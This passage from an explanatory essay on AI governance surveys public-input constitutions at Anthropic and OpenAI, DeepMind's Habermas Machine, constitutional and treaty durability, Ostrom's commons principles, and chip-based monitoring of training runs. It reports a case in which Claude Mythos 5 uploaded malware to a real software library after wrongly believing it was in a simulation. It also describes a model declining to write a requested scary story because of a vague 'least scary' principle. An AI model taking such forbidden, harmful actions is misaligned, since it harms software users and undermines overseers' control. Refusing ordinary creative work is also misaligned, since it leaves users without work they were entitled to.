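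Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. Public opinion did not determine this cutoff. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the grader. The resulting constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's, and about half of the concepts appeared in both.

### How the two models compared

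Anthropic trained two small versions of Claude that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge and language questions** | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| **School mathematics** | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| **Helpfulness, rated by people** | 6 points | 8 points |
| **Harmlessness, rated by people** | 0 points | 22 points |

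The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the gap in harmlessness only just statistically significant.

The two models differed most clearly on a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The model trained on the public's text showed less bias than the one trained on the company's text in all nine categories, including disability and physical appearance. The public had asked for a model accessible to people with disabilities, which the company's text did not mention. That may explain the result for disability, but the researchers changed the whole text at once, so they could not tell which principles caused the difference.

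On survey questions, the model trained on the public's principles gave answers slightly less like those of Americans than the other model did. This was true across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the panel's wish for impartiality.

None of these tests measured how closely a model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely such models follow particular principles.

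The instructions told participants that Anthropic would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". The company trained a research model on them but kept its own constitution for the Claude models it sold. In March 2024 it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on accessibility for people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3.

### What agreement on general statements hides

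Participants agreed on most statements, and Huang and colleagues suggest that public input could therefore "transcend partisan divides". The evidence for this is weak because the method filters out disputed statements. The researchers' example statements included one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither won enough support across the two groups, so the constitution leaves that choice open.

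People can also agree on a sentence without agreeing on what it means in practice. One of the panel's principles was "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's text declined, while the other model wrote one. Voters may have wanted an AI that doesn't threaten people, but probably few of them meant to stop it from writing scary fiction.

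Some of the principles conflict. Under one, the grader should prefer the response most likely to follow the conversation "without filter", while under others it should prefer responses that avoid hate speech and advice on breaking the law. The constitution does not rank them, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this left the trade-offs to the model.

The panel's nationality mattered too. Anthropic's constitution had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer societies. The American panel's constitution had none, although one of the example statements asked for respect for non-Western perspectives. Claude has users in many countries, most of which had no representative on the panel.

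### OpenAI starts from cases

OpenAI avoided some of these problems by asking people to judge particular responses. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, with roughly a third of the participants in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking.

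OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random guessing would have scored 50%. The model had also been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement could reflect that training rather than the Spec.

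The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned them into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, gives examples of how OpenAI responded to participants' views. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic or politician, unless it exploits the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. Many participants wanted the Spec to allow more, including political messages tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also supported allowing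 erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it agreed in principle but needed more research and safeguards first.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument on political messages, since a person who ranks four responses to one prompt can't see what happens when a campaign sends millions of tailored messages. But the company alone decided which popular requests were too risky, and it did not ask the participants whether its new wording reflected their views. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all others.

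### The Habermas Machine

Participants in both studies gave their views separately. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could help people who disagree to find a common position. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people could reach agreement through free and rational discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five:

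1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system held a simulated election to pick the best.
3. The members ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system revised the statement, and the members ranked the new versions.

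In 75 other groups, one member acted as mediator and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that AI is better than an experienced negotiator.

The researchers also measured whether discussion reduced division. Their index is the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. The index rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the index by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such change in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people only read one another's opinions, the index did not change.

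The AI may not have been essential, since an exploratory analysis found that opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. This suggests that a good summary of shared ground helps, whether a person or an AI writes it. The AI's main advantage was speed, since it produced a statement in seconds and a human took several minutes.

The statements represented minority opinions fairly well. Minorities made up 29% of the people in groups that disagreed, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. However, people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

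Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, but 200 were chosen to represent the British population. These 200 met online for three weekly sessions, without the expert witnesses that a citizens' assembly normally hears. The average effect was similar, although opinions on Brexit did not change.

Independent researchers do not appear to have repeated the experiment. Critics have mostly questioned its purpose. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, so a system that searches for the statement people agree with most may miss the point of discussion. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group can endorse a statement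 that sets out its disagreements fairly. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) raises the more practical worry that some groups are much less willing to accept AI in this role.

The participants also had nothing at stake, since no law depended on their statement, so nobody could gain by pretending to be harder to satisfy. In the talks on autonomous weapons, Russia could win concessions by holding out, and a better summary of everyone's opinions would not have removed that advantage. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about drafting a text for people who want to agree than about bargaining with holdouts.

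Later work tries to include more people. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention is now the main limit on participation, because participants must still read, write and come back as a discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) also turns to AI agents to widen participation. Such systems could save a lot of time, but people who send an AI representative may never hear the arguments that would have changed their minds.

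### Who writes the principles now

Anthropic replaced its list of principles in January 2026 with an 84-page constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits five named people at the company, several Claude models and many other contributors. More than a dozen outsiders, including a California judge and a Vatican official, reviewed it, according to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). These reviewers brought expertise but were not a sample of the public.

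Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. It says that the company intends to revise the text but doesn't say who must approve a revision, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic can therefore update it quickly, but can also remove a principle that the public likes. *In Claude We Trust?* (Shany, 2026) notes that the new text never uses the term "human rights", although the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The American panel had approved a principle that named human rights. Shany grants that the new constitution covers some of these rights, such as privacy and equal treatment, but finds others missing, such as freedom of religion.

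OpenAI also controls its own text, the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company keeps revising it as it learns from users and from public feedback, including its collective alignment work. Microsoft published a "humanist AI code of conduct" on 14 September 2026. Harvard Gazette contrasts the code's rejection of legal personhood and welfare for AI with Anthropic's statement that it is deeply uncertain about Claude's moral status.

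Publishing these texts lets outsiders compare them with what the models do. The two do not always match, so even a panel with full control over the wording would not fully control the model. Harvard Gazette describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a real public software library after wrongly concluding that it was in a simulation. The malware stayed up for less than an hour, but the upload arguably broke one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions.

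### Giving a panel real power

*Living constitutions* (2026) applies Sherry Arnstein's 1969 scale of public participation. At the bottom, officials stage participation to justify a decision they have already made. In the middle, they consult people but don't have to act on the answers. At the top, citizens share or hold the power to decide. The Anthropic and OpenAI exercises belong in the middle. *Living constitutions* adds that whoever designs the procedure also makes choices about values, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's researchers did when they selected the sample, the prompts and the cutoff.

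*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council that would move the public closer to the top of Arnstein's scale. Its members, 100 randomly selected Americans, would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions from texts submitted by AI companies, research groups and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A federal agency would test models trained on each text but would have no vote. Companies could ignore the council's choices but would lose access to federal contracts that required one of the three constitutions.

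The council would work with complete texts, so its members would have to consider how principles fit together, which the Polis voters never did. The contracts would give companies a reason to accept a text they disliked, much as access to the European market does for the AI Act. But the federal government would also shape the models through its purchasing terms, and it would help compile the council's training material. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that a law dictating the contents of these documents would also face a First Amendment obstacle, because the amendment protects free speech. A condition on government purchases might be easier to defend in court than a general requirement.

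An American council would still leave out most of the people who use these models. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. This assembly would have a better claim to speak for users everywhere. But it could not withhold contracts, so its decisions would bind a company only if governments enforced them or the company had agreed in advance to follow them.

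## What large samples of constitutions and treaties show

Most agreements get little attention, unlike famous successes such as the Montreal Protocol or famous failures such as the Baruch Plan. Lessons from famous cases may not hold for ordinary ones, so researchers have looked for patterns across hundreds of constitutions, treaties and local institutions. Constitutions are a useful comparison because, like rules for powerful technology, they have to restrain powerful people long after their authors are gone. But the best-known one, the US Constitution, is a poor guide to the rest.

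### The Philadelphia Convention of 1787

From 1781 the thirteen American states cooperated under the Articles of Confederation. Congress could not levy taxes, and any amendment needed the approval of every state. In 1782 Rhode Island blocked an import duty meant to pay the country's war debts.

In May 1787 delegates met in Philadelphia to revise the Articles of Confederation, but they wrote a new constitution instead. Fifty-five men from every state except Rhode Island took part over four months. Teaching American History's *Twelve Action Committees* reports that they met in secret and that James Madison of Virginia defended this as a way to encourage free discussion. They could also reopen earlier decisions, and the official journal did not record how each man voted, so a delegate could change his mind without embarrassment. Some historians later took the secrecy as evidence of an upper-class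 plot against democracy.

The worst deadlock was over representation. Large states wanted seats in proportion to population, small states wanted equal votes, and by late June some delegates were threatening to leave. The convention gave the problem to a committee with one member from each of the eleven states present. Teaching American History points out that the delegates elected people inclined to compromise, such as Benjamin Franklin, over strong nationalists such as Madison. The resulting compromise created a House of Representatives based on population and a Senate in which every state has the same vote. The compromise passed on 16 July by five states to four, with Massachusetts divided. In all, the convention used twelve committees, most of them to settle details and remaining disputes in August and September.

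The delegates also dropped the requirement of unanimity. The Constitution would take effect among the states that ratified it once there were nine, and New Hampshire became the ninth in June 1788. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, when it ratified by 34 votes to 32, days after the US Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it. The Montreal Protocol later also combined a minimum number of ratifications with a threat to outsiders' trade. Critics of the Constitution gained something too, because the states added ten amendments protecting individual rights in 1791. The states have added seventeen more since.

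Enslaved people suffered most from this bargain and had no say in it. In 1790 there were about 700,000 of them, roughly 18% of the population. The Constitution counted three-fifths of them when allocating House seats, which gave slave states more power in Congress and in presidential elections. It also required free states to return people who escaped. An early draft would have barred Congress from ever stopping the import of slaves. A committee proposed lifting the bar in 1800, but the convention changed the date to 1808 and prohibited amending the clause before then. In the four years before 1808, South Carolina alone imported about 40,000 Africans.

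The amendment rule then protected slavery. An amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, and in 1860 fifteen states allowed slavery. If all fifteen had refused to abolish it, 45 others would have had to agree, which would have required 60 states in total. The country has only 50 today. Slavery ended in 1865, after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The Constitution had left its member states better off than the Articles did, but its durability also prolonged the harm to enslaved people, who had no part in writing it.

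### How long constitutions usually last

The US Constitution has been in force for 237 years, and almost no other constitution has lasted nearly as long. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counts 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. By 2006, governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, which left 192 in force. The paper treats a constitution as ended if a government suspends it, or replaces it without following its own amendment procedure. By that definition, the Articles of Confederation ended after eight years, because the Philadelphia delegates replaced them without following the Articles' amendment procedure.

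The 192 surviving constitutions make it hard to calculate a typical lifespan. A constitution adopted in 2000 and still in force in 2006 will last at least six years, but its full lifespan is unknown. Leaving out such constitutions would bias the sample towards short-lived ones, and treating them as if they had ended in 2006 would understate their lifespans. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, counts each constitution only for the years it was under observation.

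Suppose two of ten constitutions end in their first year, so 80% survive it. Two of the remaining eight are only a year old, so they are left out of the second-year count. If one of the other six ends in its second year, five-sixths survive that year. The estimated chance of surviving both years is 0.8 × 5/6, or about 67%.

Elkins and colleagues estimated that half of all constitutions last no more than 18 years. About 7% last less than two years, and between 19% and 25% last at least 50 (the paper gives both figures). The average is about 32 years in Western Europe, 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. The overall average has also fallen, from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 since.

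Published figures for a constitution's typical lifespan range from 8 to 19 years, partly because they use different samples and measures. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2006), an early draft covering 736 constitutions, gave a median of 8 years and a mean of 14.9. The mean is higher because a few constitutions lasted much longer than the rest. The 2007 paper added more cases and gave a mean of 17. The figures of 18 and 19 are estimates that allow for constitutions still in force. Descriptions of the 2009 book *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, also differ. A University of Illinois page puts the age that only half of constitutions outlive at nineteen years, while the publisher's description puts it at nine.

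By any of these figures, the American constitution has lasted exceptionally long. If half of all surviving constitutions ended every 18 years, whatever their age, only about one in 9,000 would reach 237. The real odds are better because the risk seems to fall once a constitution is nearly 50. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton 2014) found that 14 of more than 900 constitutions had ever reached 100. Most of the rest were too recent to have done so, but of the 37 constitutions that countries wrote between 1789 and 1814, only the American and the Norwegian survive.

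### What helps a constitution survive

Elkins and colleagues attribute the end of most constitutions to leaders who want more power than the text allows. President Getúlio Vargas of Brazil, for instance, scrapped the 1934 constitution after three years because it barred his re-election. People can stop such a leader if enough of them resist together, but someone who protests alone may go to prison. A written constitution helps them coordinate by giving everyone the same standard for judging when the leader has broken the rules.

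The researchers looked for features that make resistance more likely, or that let a leader change the rules legally instead of scrapping them. They settled on flexibility, inclusion and specificity, though the evidence is better for some of these than for others.

The evidence is strongest for flexibility. Elkins and colleagues estimated how easy each constitution was to amend from features of its amendment procedure, such as the majority required and the number of bodies that must approve. They used these features instead of a simple count of amendments because the same political upheaval can cause both amendments and replacements. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. Allowing courts to review laws, which lets judges reinterpret an old text, was associated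 with a 43% lower risk of the constitution ending in any given year.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. If a president removes a term limit by amendment, the constitution counts as surviving, but if the president does so by adopting a new constitution, the old one counts as having ended. In the 1990s several Latin American presidents chose amendment, and their constitutions lasted partly because they could be changed this way. This is a limited problem because most amendments are small. Across 92 features, amended constitutions closely matched their earlier versions (a correlation of 0.98), while replacements differed much more from the texts before them (0.53). Calm countries may also be more willing to adopt easy amendment procedures, in which case the calm explains some of the survival. The researchers adjusted for coups, wars, wealth and ethnic divisions, but other differences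 between countries could still affect the result.

The evidence that inclusion makes constitutions last longer is more mixed. The researchers had no systematic record of who took part in the drafting, so they relied on indirect measures. Constitutions written while a country was becoming more democratic lasted slightly longer, and those written under foreign occupation did not end significantly sooner. Constitutions approved by a referendum or an elected convention lasted longer in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a referendum may be a poor measure of what people want.

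Detailed constitutions lasted longer, although the researchers had expected them to fail sooner because detail goes out of date and constrains leaders. Ginsburg and Melton now explain that detail shows that the parties trusted one another enough to agree on it, and that it gives interest groups something to defend. This explanation is plausible, but it was devised after the result was known, so it needs testing on new data.

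Norway's constitution of 1814 fits the three features much better than America's does.

| | Norway, 1814 | United States, 1787 |
|---|---|---|
| **Drafters** | 112 elected delegates, 37 of them peasants | 55 delegates, chosen by state legislatures |
| **Length at adoption** | 7,424 words | About 4,500 words |
| **Who must approve an amendment** | One parliament proposes it, and a later one passes it by two-thirds | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress, then three-quarters of the states |
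| **Amendments by 2014** | 316 | 27 |

Norway amended its constitution to turn a monarchy into a parliamentary democracy and to extend the vote in stages, from property owners and officials to all men in 1898 and women in 1913. Ginsburg and Melton therefore recommend Norway as a better model than the United States. Norway's foreign ministry paid for their study, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), although the argument matches their earlier work. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, compares the US Constitution to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived to 122 although she smoked until 117 and started again a year later. Judges have helped the US Constitution adapt by reinterpreting it, and elected state conventions made its approval more inclusive than its drafting. Even so, its age is not a reason to copy its amendment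 rule.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Constitutions and treaties can survive for decades without achieving their purpose. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered every quantitative study they could find of whether treaties had changed anything. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies, 82 of which gave enough detail for their results to be combined in a meta-analysis.

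Treaties on trade and finance generally achieved their aims. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Studies even linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments won praise for signing it and faced few consequences for breaking it.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that outside trade and finance, the only mechanism that made a detectable difference was enforcement through penalties such as fines or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not. Smaller negotiating groups tended to produce more effective treaties, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest this is because large groups that work by consensus weaken the text. In a Nautilus interview, *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier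 said groups of fewer than about five countries are more effective.

The finding on oversight is compatible with the case for verification, because in a repeated game, early discovery deters cheating only if the other parties then stop cooperating. That threat is believable in trade, where a country can answer a broken promise by raising its own tariffs. This may be why trade treaties worked with or without formal penalties. Human rights treaties lack this threat, since no government will respond to torture in a neighbouring country by torturing its own citizens. Monitoring without any response is therefore likely to achieve little. The meta-analysis is consistent with that, but doesn't show that monitoring is useless when the parties are able and willing to respond.

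The studies also found the largest effects when treaties were signed. Effects were much smaller at ratification and absent when a treaty came into force, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Hoffman and Poirier infer that the attention and contacts during negotiations may change behaviour more than the law does. But governments may also sign treaties just after changing their policies for other reasons, which would produce the same pattern.

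### What such studies can miss

The meta-analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist. Most treaties are therefore untested, which does not mean they failed. The 53 are not a random sample, because researchers study treaties that interest them and for which they can get data. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam et al., 2016), the plan for the review, limited it to quantitative studies of health and the many social conditions that affect it, from war to trade. A treaty's success in preventing a war or an arms race might never appear in such data, because nobody can count events that did not happen.

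Averages also hide exceptions, such as the Montreal Protocol among environmental treaties. The review also combined results on a scale that mixes the size of an effect with how precisely researchers measured it. Suppose two studies each find that a treaty cut pollution by 2%, with a margin of uncertainty (the standard error) of 2 percentage points in one and half a point in the other. Dividing the effect by its standard error gives scores of 1 and 4. The second study provides much stronger evidence of an effect, but both studies found the same reduction in pollution.

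Comparing countries that join a treaty with those that don't can overstate or understate the treaty's effect. Suppose ten of twenty countries had already decided to stop using a chemical, and only those ten join a treaty that bans it. The treaty would appear to have caused the whole difference between the two groups, although it changed nothing. If a treaty instead leads every company in the world to abandon the chemical, including companies in countries that never joined, the same comparison would show no effect.

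Following countries over time helps, but Chilton and Posner (2018) argue in *Treaties and Human Rights* that recent studies may have credited treaties with improvements that were part of a longer trend. Researchers cannot settle the matter with an experiment because they cannot assign treaties to countries at random. The same doubt applies to the finding on enforcement, since governments that accept penalties may be the ones that already planned to comply.

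The meta-analysis is still good evidence against assuming that a treaty will work just because many countries have signed it. But its data don't fully support its advice that treaties without enforcement are rarely worth the effort.

### Time limits and ways out

Governments usually give their international agreements an end date. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, dating from 1925 to 2004. Random selection avoids the bias towards famous cases. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), Koremenos reports that more than half of the agreements have an end date. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos puts the share at just over half for environmental agreements and over 80% for economic ones.

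Koremenos attributes this preference to uncertainty. If nobody can predict who will gain from an agreement in ten years, each party fears getting stuck with bad terms. In 1962, coffee-exporting countries agreed on quotas to raise and stabilise the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. The two sides probably could not have agreed on permanent quotas, but they could accept quotas that lasted a few years. Later agreements in 1968, 1976 and 1983 revised the quotas, and Brazil's share of exports fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Cooperation under these temporary agreements lasted about 25 years.

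A time limit also eases the bargaining problem Fearon identified, in which states hold out for better terms because they expect the terms to last. In the distress-signal example, the patient state gains an extra 10 if its preferred format is used forever, but only about 4 if the states will choose again after five rounds, so it has less reason to hold out.

The drawback is that every renewal gives the parties a chance to leave. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided that risk in 1995 by making the treaty permanent, whereas the New START limits on nuclear weapons lapsed in February 2026. But a permanent treaty isn't necessarily a serious one, because, as Koremenos argues, governments often accept permanent treaties whose text is too vague to require much of them.

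About 70% of the agreements in the sample let members withdraw, and 19% have escape clauses, which let a member suspend some duties without leaving. Notice periods can stop a government from leaving on impulse. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, which allowed no withdrawals for its first three years and then required a year's notice. The exit took effect only in November 2020, and President Biden reversed it 107 days later. But the three-year bar no longer applied when Trump gave notice again in January 2025, so the United States left a year later.

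An exit clause may also persuade hesitant governments to join, but *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) notes that researchers know little about whether it does. Koremenos's data likewise show much more clearly which terms governments choose than whether those terms work.

### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

Some of the best evidence on long-lasting rules comes from villages. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries without exhausting them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. An official could fine offenders and keep half the money.

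Each herder gains by adding a cow and all lose if everyone does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared lasting institutions with failed ones and proposed eight principles that the lasting ones tended to share:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can help change them.
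4. Monitors answer to the users, or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users have a cheap, quick way to settle disputes.
7. The government lets them organise themselves.
8. Large systems consist of smaller groups nested within bigger ones.

The third principle resembles the constitutional findings on inclusion and flexibility. The fourth and fifth combine monitoring with a response to violations, which many of the treaties in the meta-analysis lacked. Monitoring can take very little effort. Where Spanish farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the next farmer in line has a strong incentive to check that the one before stops on time.

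Ostrom had relied on a small number of cases, so in 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies that tested her principles. They found good support for the principles overall and suggested splitting three of them in two. For example, they separated who may use a resource from where the resource ends. Some critics had objected that firm boundaries don't suit people such as nomadic herders, who need to share land flexibly when rain fails in one place.

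The 91 studies have some of the same weaknesses as the treaty evaluations. Researchers chose which communities to visit, and communities whose members already trust one another may find it easier to set up such rules and keep them. Most of the groups were also small and lived close to what they shared. A herder in Törbel could count a neighbour's cows, while governments have often had to negotiate for years over the right to inspect one another's factories.

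## Whether these lessons carry over to frontier AI

Many proposals for international AI rules borrow from nuclear history. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, often points to the International Atomic Energy Agency when asked how to regulate AI. Dario Amodei has compared himself to Leo Szilard, a physicist who worked on the wartime bomb project. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* collects these comparisons and argues that nuclear history can inspire rules for AI but can't supply a template.

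The essay first disputes the nuclear record. Sweden and Switzerland dropped their weapons programmes largely because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil dropped theirs after becoming democracies, which adds to the doubts about how much credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves. Avoiding nuclear war also took luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials planned an invasion without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear forces on the island, and a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo against American ships. If the nuclear system survived partly by luck, the same system applied to AI might fail even if AI closely resembled nuclear technology.

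### What the comparison is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of the technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz found that many of them make arguments that don't depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, and others cite the plans of 1946 to show that governments once took radical proposals seriously.

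Other writers look for mistakes to avoid. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. An AI company may therefore have much less time than it expects if it plans to rely on secrecy to keep its lead and to leave its safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's advantage.

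This is a fair defence of the analogy, but the review can't show how often the analogy misleads, because Hatz included only works that engaged closely with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI. Work by a writer who studied that history and found nothing useful would probably not be among the 43.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It concludes that different kinds of AI suit different governance models.

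| Kind of AI | Closest model |
|---|---|
| **Serious, broad risks; expensive to build and use; depends on equipment that others can monitor** | Nuclear technology |
| **Minimal risks** | The internet |
| **Easy to obtain but possibly very dangerous** | Genetic engineering |

This is more useful than searching for a single best analogy, but a model can change rows. A frontier model belongs in the first row while its developer keeps it on guarded servers, and it moves to the third if the developer publishes its weights or someone steals them.

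### Software that anyone can copy

Vermeer advises caution about governing AI the way governments tried to govern encryption. The history of encryption shows how hard it is to contain software. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages. At the time, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, but copies of PGP soon spread abroad over the internet. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's code as a printed book, which the export controls did not cover. The government relaxed most of the restrictions in 2000.

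An AI model is almost as easy to move. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Inspectors' main accounting tool for detecting diverted plutonium is to check whether the closing stock is smaller than it should be. This doesn't work for AI models, because copying one leaves the original in place. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly.

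These objections are strong against any plan to control finished models but weaker against a rule about making new ones, because training a frontier model takes a huge amount of equipment.

### Counting chips instead of models

Suppose a training run needs 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. To finish in 90 days, a developer needs about 160,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips draw about 225 megawatts, as much as a small city. A building that uses so much power would be hard to hide. Very few companies can make such chips, so inspectors could also start counting them at the factory.

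The accounts would have gaps, as they do at large plutonium plants. If a country has two million of these chips and inspectors can account for 98% of them, the missing 40,000 could finish the same run in about a year. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. If better methods halve the computing needed every year, the run will take only 20,000 chips and 28 megawatts after three years. Inspectors would then have to look for smaller and smaller sites, or accept that the rule no longer covers models it once did.

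Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through what such a system would require of the United States and China:

1. Both governments pass laws that require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed.
2. Developers declare any training run above an agreed size in advance. An undeclared run is a breach.
3. A jointly run technical body compares the records with an inventory of chips and with other monitoring.
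4. If something doesn't fit, the body asks for access to the site under agreed conditions.
5. The parties decide beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what will follow.

This arrangement would give each party warning of a rival's progress without limiting that progress. The parties might still refuse it, because records detailed enough to reassure a rival may also reveal how a company trains its models or where a country is vulnerable. AI makes this worse, since a better tool for spotting hidden training runs is also better at extracting secrets from the records. Daley therefore expects improvements in one part of the system to create problems in another. The leading country may also prefer to have no warning system if it thinks a short lead could become permanent.

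It is well established that large data centres are visible and that training at this scale needs a great many chips. The monitoring system is still a proposal. Engineers have suggested chips that could prove cryptographically how they were used without disclosing the details, but no two rival governments have yet relied on such chips or opened their data centres to each other. Mauricio Baker, in a work included in Hatz's review, argues that enough preparation could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have already handled. That is plausible, but governments would have to start that work well before they needed it.

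The United States already controls access to chips, but against China rather than jointly with it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Export controls give the United States practice in tracking chips, but they also give China reason to suspect that a shared inventory would help Washington find and close gaps in those controls.

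### Companies, speed and general use

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most frontier models. AI differs in this respect from the nuclear case but not from several others. Private firms made nearly all the CFCs that the Montreal Protocol phased out, and chemical companies admit inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each treaty bound states, which then bound their companies, an approach that requires domestic law first. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) likewise calls governing AI at home the harder and more urgent task.

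The pace of change is a more serious problem. Nuclear inspectors gained new powers six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol took three years to tighten their first limits. Either delay would be very long for a technology whose capabilities can change within months. A treaty could let a technical body adjust its limits, but governments would then have to accept limits they hadn't seen when they signed. A duty to report incidents would probably stay useful for longer than a limit on computing power, because a break-in would still have to be reported whatever model caused it.

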